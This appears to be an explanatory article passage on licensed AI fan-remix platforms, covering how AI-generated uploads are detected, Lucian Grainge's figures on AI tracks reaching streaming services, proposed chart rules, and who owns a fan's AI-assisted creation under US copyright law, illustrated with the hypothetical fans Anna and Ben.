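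A fan's remix that keeps the original vocal shares thousands of fingerprint pairs with the official single, so a poorly designed system would flag the single as a leaked remix. The software has to exclude whatever matches the original and check only the rest. A slowed-down copy leaves nothing else to check, so a fingerprint can't show whether it came from the platform or from free software. Only a watermark, a hidden identifier added to the sound, could show that, though heavy compression or re-recording can damage it.

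Detection can also stop a copy only where a website runs the search and acts on the result, and nobody can scan songs that friends send each other in encrypted messages. On public sites, though, detection allows a compromise. YouTube's Content ID lets a rights holder block a matching video, track it or take its advertising revenue. If ElevenLabs registered Anna's version there, she could post it and the songwriters could earn from it. That would answer much of Nash's first premise without a walled garden, at least on sites with such a system.

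### Grainge's 90,000 tracks

Another reason for Universal to keep fans' creations off streaming services is that those services are already full of AI music. Grainge raised this again with investors after the third-quarter 2026 results. *Lucian Grainge lobt Frank Briegmann vor internationalen Investoren* (Schlinger, 2026) reports him as saying that around 10,000 AI tracks were arriving on the platforms in early 2025 and that more than 90,000 fully AI-generated ones were arriving now. He added that their number was rising faster than the protective measures.

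Schlinger's summary doesn't give a period for either number, but both are almost certainly daily. A total of 90,000 would make no sense, because Deezer alone had detected over 42 million fully AI-generated tracks by August 2026. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), up from about 10,000 in January 2025 and 75,000 in April 2026, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026). Nash gave a figure of 60,000 a day on an earlier call, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more*. Grainge was probably using Deezer's data or something very close to it, in which case he was describing one service, not the whole market.

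Uploads are also a poor measure of listening. AI tracks make up more than half of uploads to Deezer on peak days but only 1 to 3% of its streams. If Deezer's 2025 estimate that up to 85% of those streams are fraudulent still holds, genuine listening to fully AI-generated music could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams. Grainge's best example, the blues, has a similar weakness. He said AI acts without clear labels had up to five of the top ten albums on some large platforms' blues charts. Digimuziek found four AI acts in the top 12 of Billboard's blues chart but noted that relatively few sales are enough for a high position on such a small chart.

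Grainge did not present any of this as an argument against AI. He called for "licensed innovation", transparency and fair economic conditions, and said that tracks made unethically should never earn money on the same basis as music with real and lasting demand. Licensing and demand are separate tests. A remix from the ElevenLabs platform would pass the first because Universal licensed it, but it might well fail the second, since most fans' remixes will be played only a couple of times by a few friends. Low demand doesn't matter in a closed service, but on Spotify a million unwanted licensed remixes would clutter the search results as much as unlicensed ones.

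In July 2026, Universal, Sony and Warner proposed admitting AI-assisted songs to the charts only if they use a licensed tool, are primarily the work of a human and involve no streaming fraud, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). An exported fan remix would meet the licensing condition. Whether it was primarily human work would depend on how the rules treat the original singer's performance, which makes up most of the remix but wasn't recorded for it.

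Even a fan with permission to publish might get little exposure or no payment on some streaming services. Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and plans to let users exclude them from search. Its software detects how someone made the audio, whether or not it is licensed. Tidal pays nothing for AI music, according to Digimuziek.

### Who owns a fan's creation

Ownership is separate from all four permissions. Anna could own her new lyrics but have no right to publish them with the tune. She could also have permission to publish a recording that nobody owns.

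In the United States, copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image and listed his software as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The appeals court did not decide how much a person using AI as a tool has to do to qualify as the author.

In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of the output with current technology, because they don't give enough control over the details. Putting more effort into the prompts doesn't change this. The Office had earlier refused to register an AI-generated picture as it stood, although the artist Jason Allen said he had used at least 624 prompts. People can still own any creative material they contributed that remains recognisable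 in the output, as well as their creative choices in selecting, arranging or modifying what the software produces. The Office applied that last principle in the same month as the report, when it registered an image that its maker had assembled by regenerating one area after another. Courts don't have to follow the Office's view, but the Office decides what people can register.

A remix must also satisfy the rules for derivative works, which are new works based on existing ones. The fan can own only what she adds, and the law denies protection to any part of the new work that uses the old one unlawfully. In 1989 a Californian court applied this to a writer who had set out a plot for *Rocky IV* without permission, and held that he had no copyright in any of it. An underrated advantage of a licensed platform is that Anna could own a new verse that she might not own if she had added it to an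 unauthorised remix.

#### Anna writes new lyrics

Anna wrote three verses about how her friends met, so she owns the words, even if software sings them. If she had only changed "baby" to "Alexandra", she would own nothing new, because copyright doesn't cover names and short phrases. Her claim would also be weaker if her lines closely followed the original lyrics.

Anna owns only the words. The melody still belongs to the songwriter or publisher, and the generated singing and guitar probably belong to nobody. If Anna sang the verses herself, she would also initially own the recording of her performance.

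Anna would then need the publisher's permission to release the song, and the publisher would need hers to reuse her verses. She can still use the verses on their own, for example by printing them on the wedding invitation. Publishers won't like thousands of fans each owning a few lines, especially if the original songwriter later writes something similar and a fan accuses the songwriter of copying.

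#### Ben presses a button

Another fan, Ben, chooses the same ballad and taps "bossa nova". Picking one option from a menu is very unlikely to make him an author of anything.

ElevenLabs doesn't own the result by default either, since its software, like Thaler's, is not an author. But if the preset reuses a guitar pattern that someone at the company composed and recorded, ElevenLabs may own that pattern wherever it appears. The songwriter's rights in the tune and words still apply, as do the label's rights in the recording if the version keeps the original vocal.

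If the software generated the whole performance, though, there may be no copyright in the new recording. Someone who copied Ben's version without permission would then infringe the copyright in the composition but not in any recording. A label would have no rights of its own to enforce, unless the singer's voice rights were involved. This gives Universal a reason, which Nash didn't mention, to like closed services, because encryption and contracts can keep the audio in one place even when copyright doesn't protect it.

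Many fans will fall between Anna and Ben. Someone who spends an evening moving sections, choosing among twenty generated drum parts and adjusting the mix could own that arrangement, much as the maker of the registered image owns theirs. The right would be thin, so others could use the same drum part in a different arrangement.

#### What the terms can change

The platform's terms can transfer Anna's rights to someone else. In the United States, a copyright transfer requires a signed document, but a federal appeals court held in 2013 that clicking to accept a website's terms can count as one. By accepting the terms at registration, Anna might therefore give a publisher the rights to every lyric she writes in the app. The terms could instead let her keep those rights and only license her words to the songwriter and the platform, which would solve the publisher's problem almost as well and seem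 far less greedy. Many fans will also be under 18, and minors in most states can cancel contracts, so a 15-year-old might be able to cancel a transfer.

Terms of service can't create a copyright that the law doesn't grant. If ElevenLabs tells Ben he owns his output, in practice that means ElevenLabs won't claim it. He still couldn't stop a stranger from copying the generated guitar part.

A contract can restrict Ben even where copyright doesn't. The terms can forbid him to record or post his version, and the platform can close his account if he does. The terms don't bind a friend who finds the clip online and never signed up. Universal would have to rely on whatever rights remain in the song, the original recording or the singer's voice to act against the friend. If Ben's version is a bossa nova sung by an invented voice, only the rights in the song remain.
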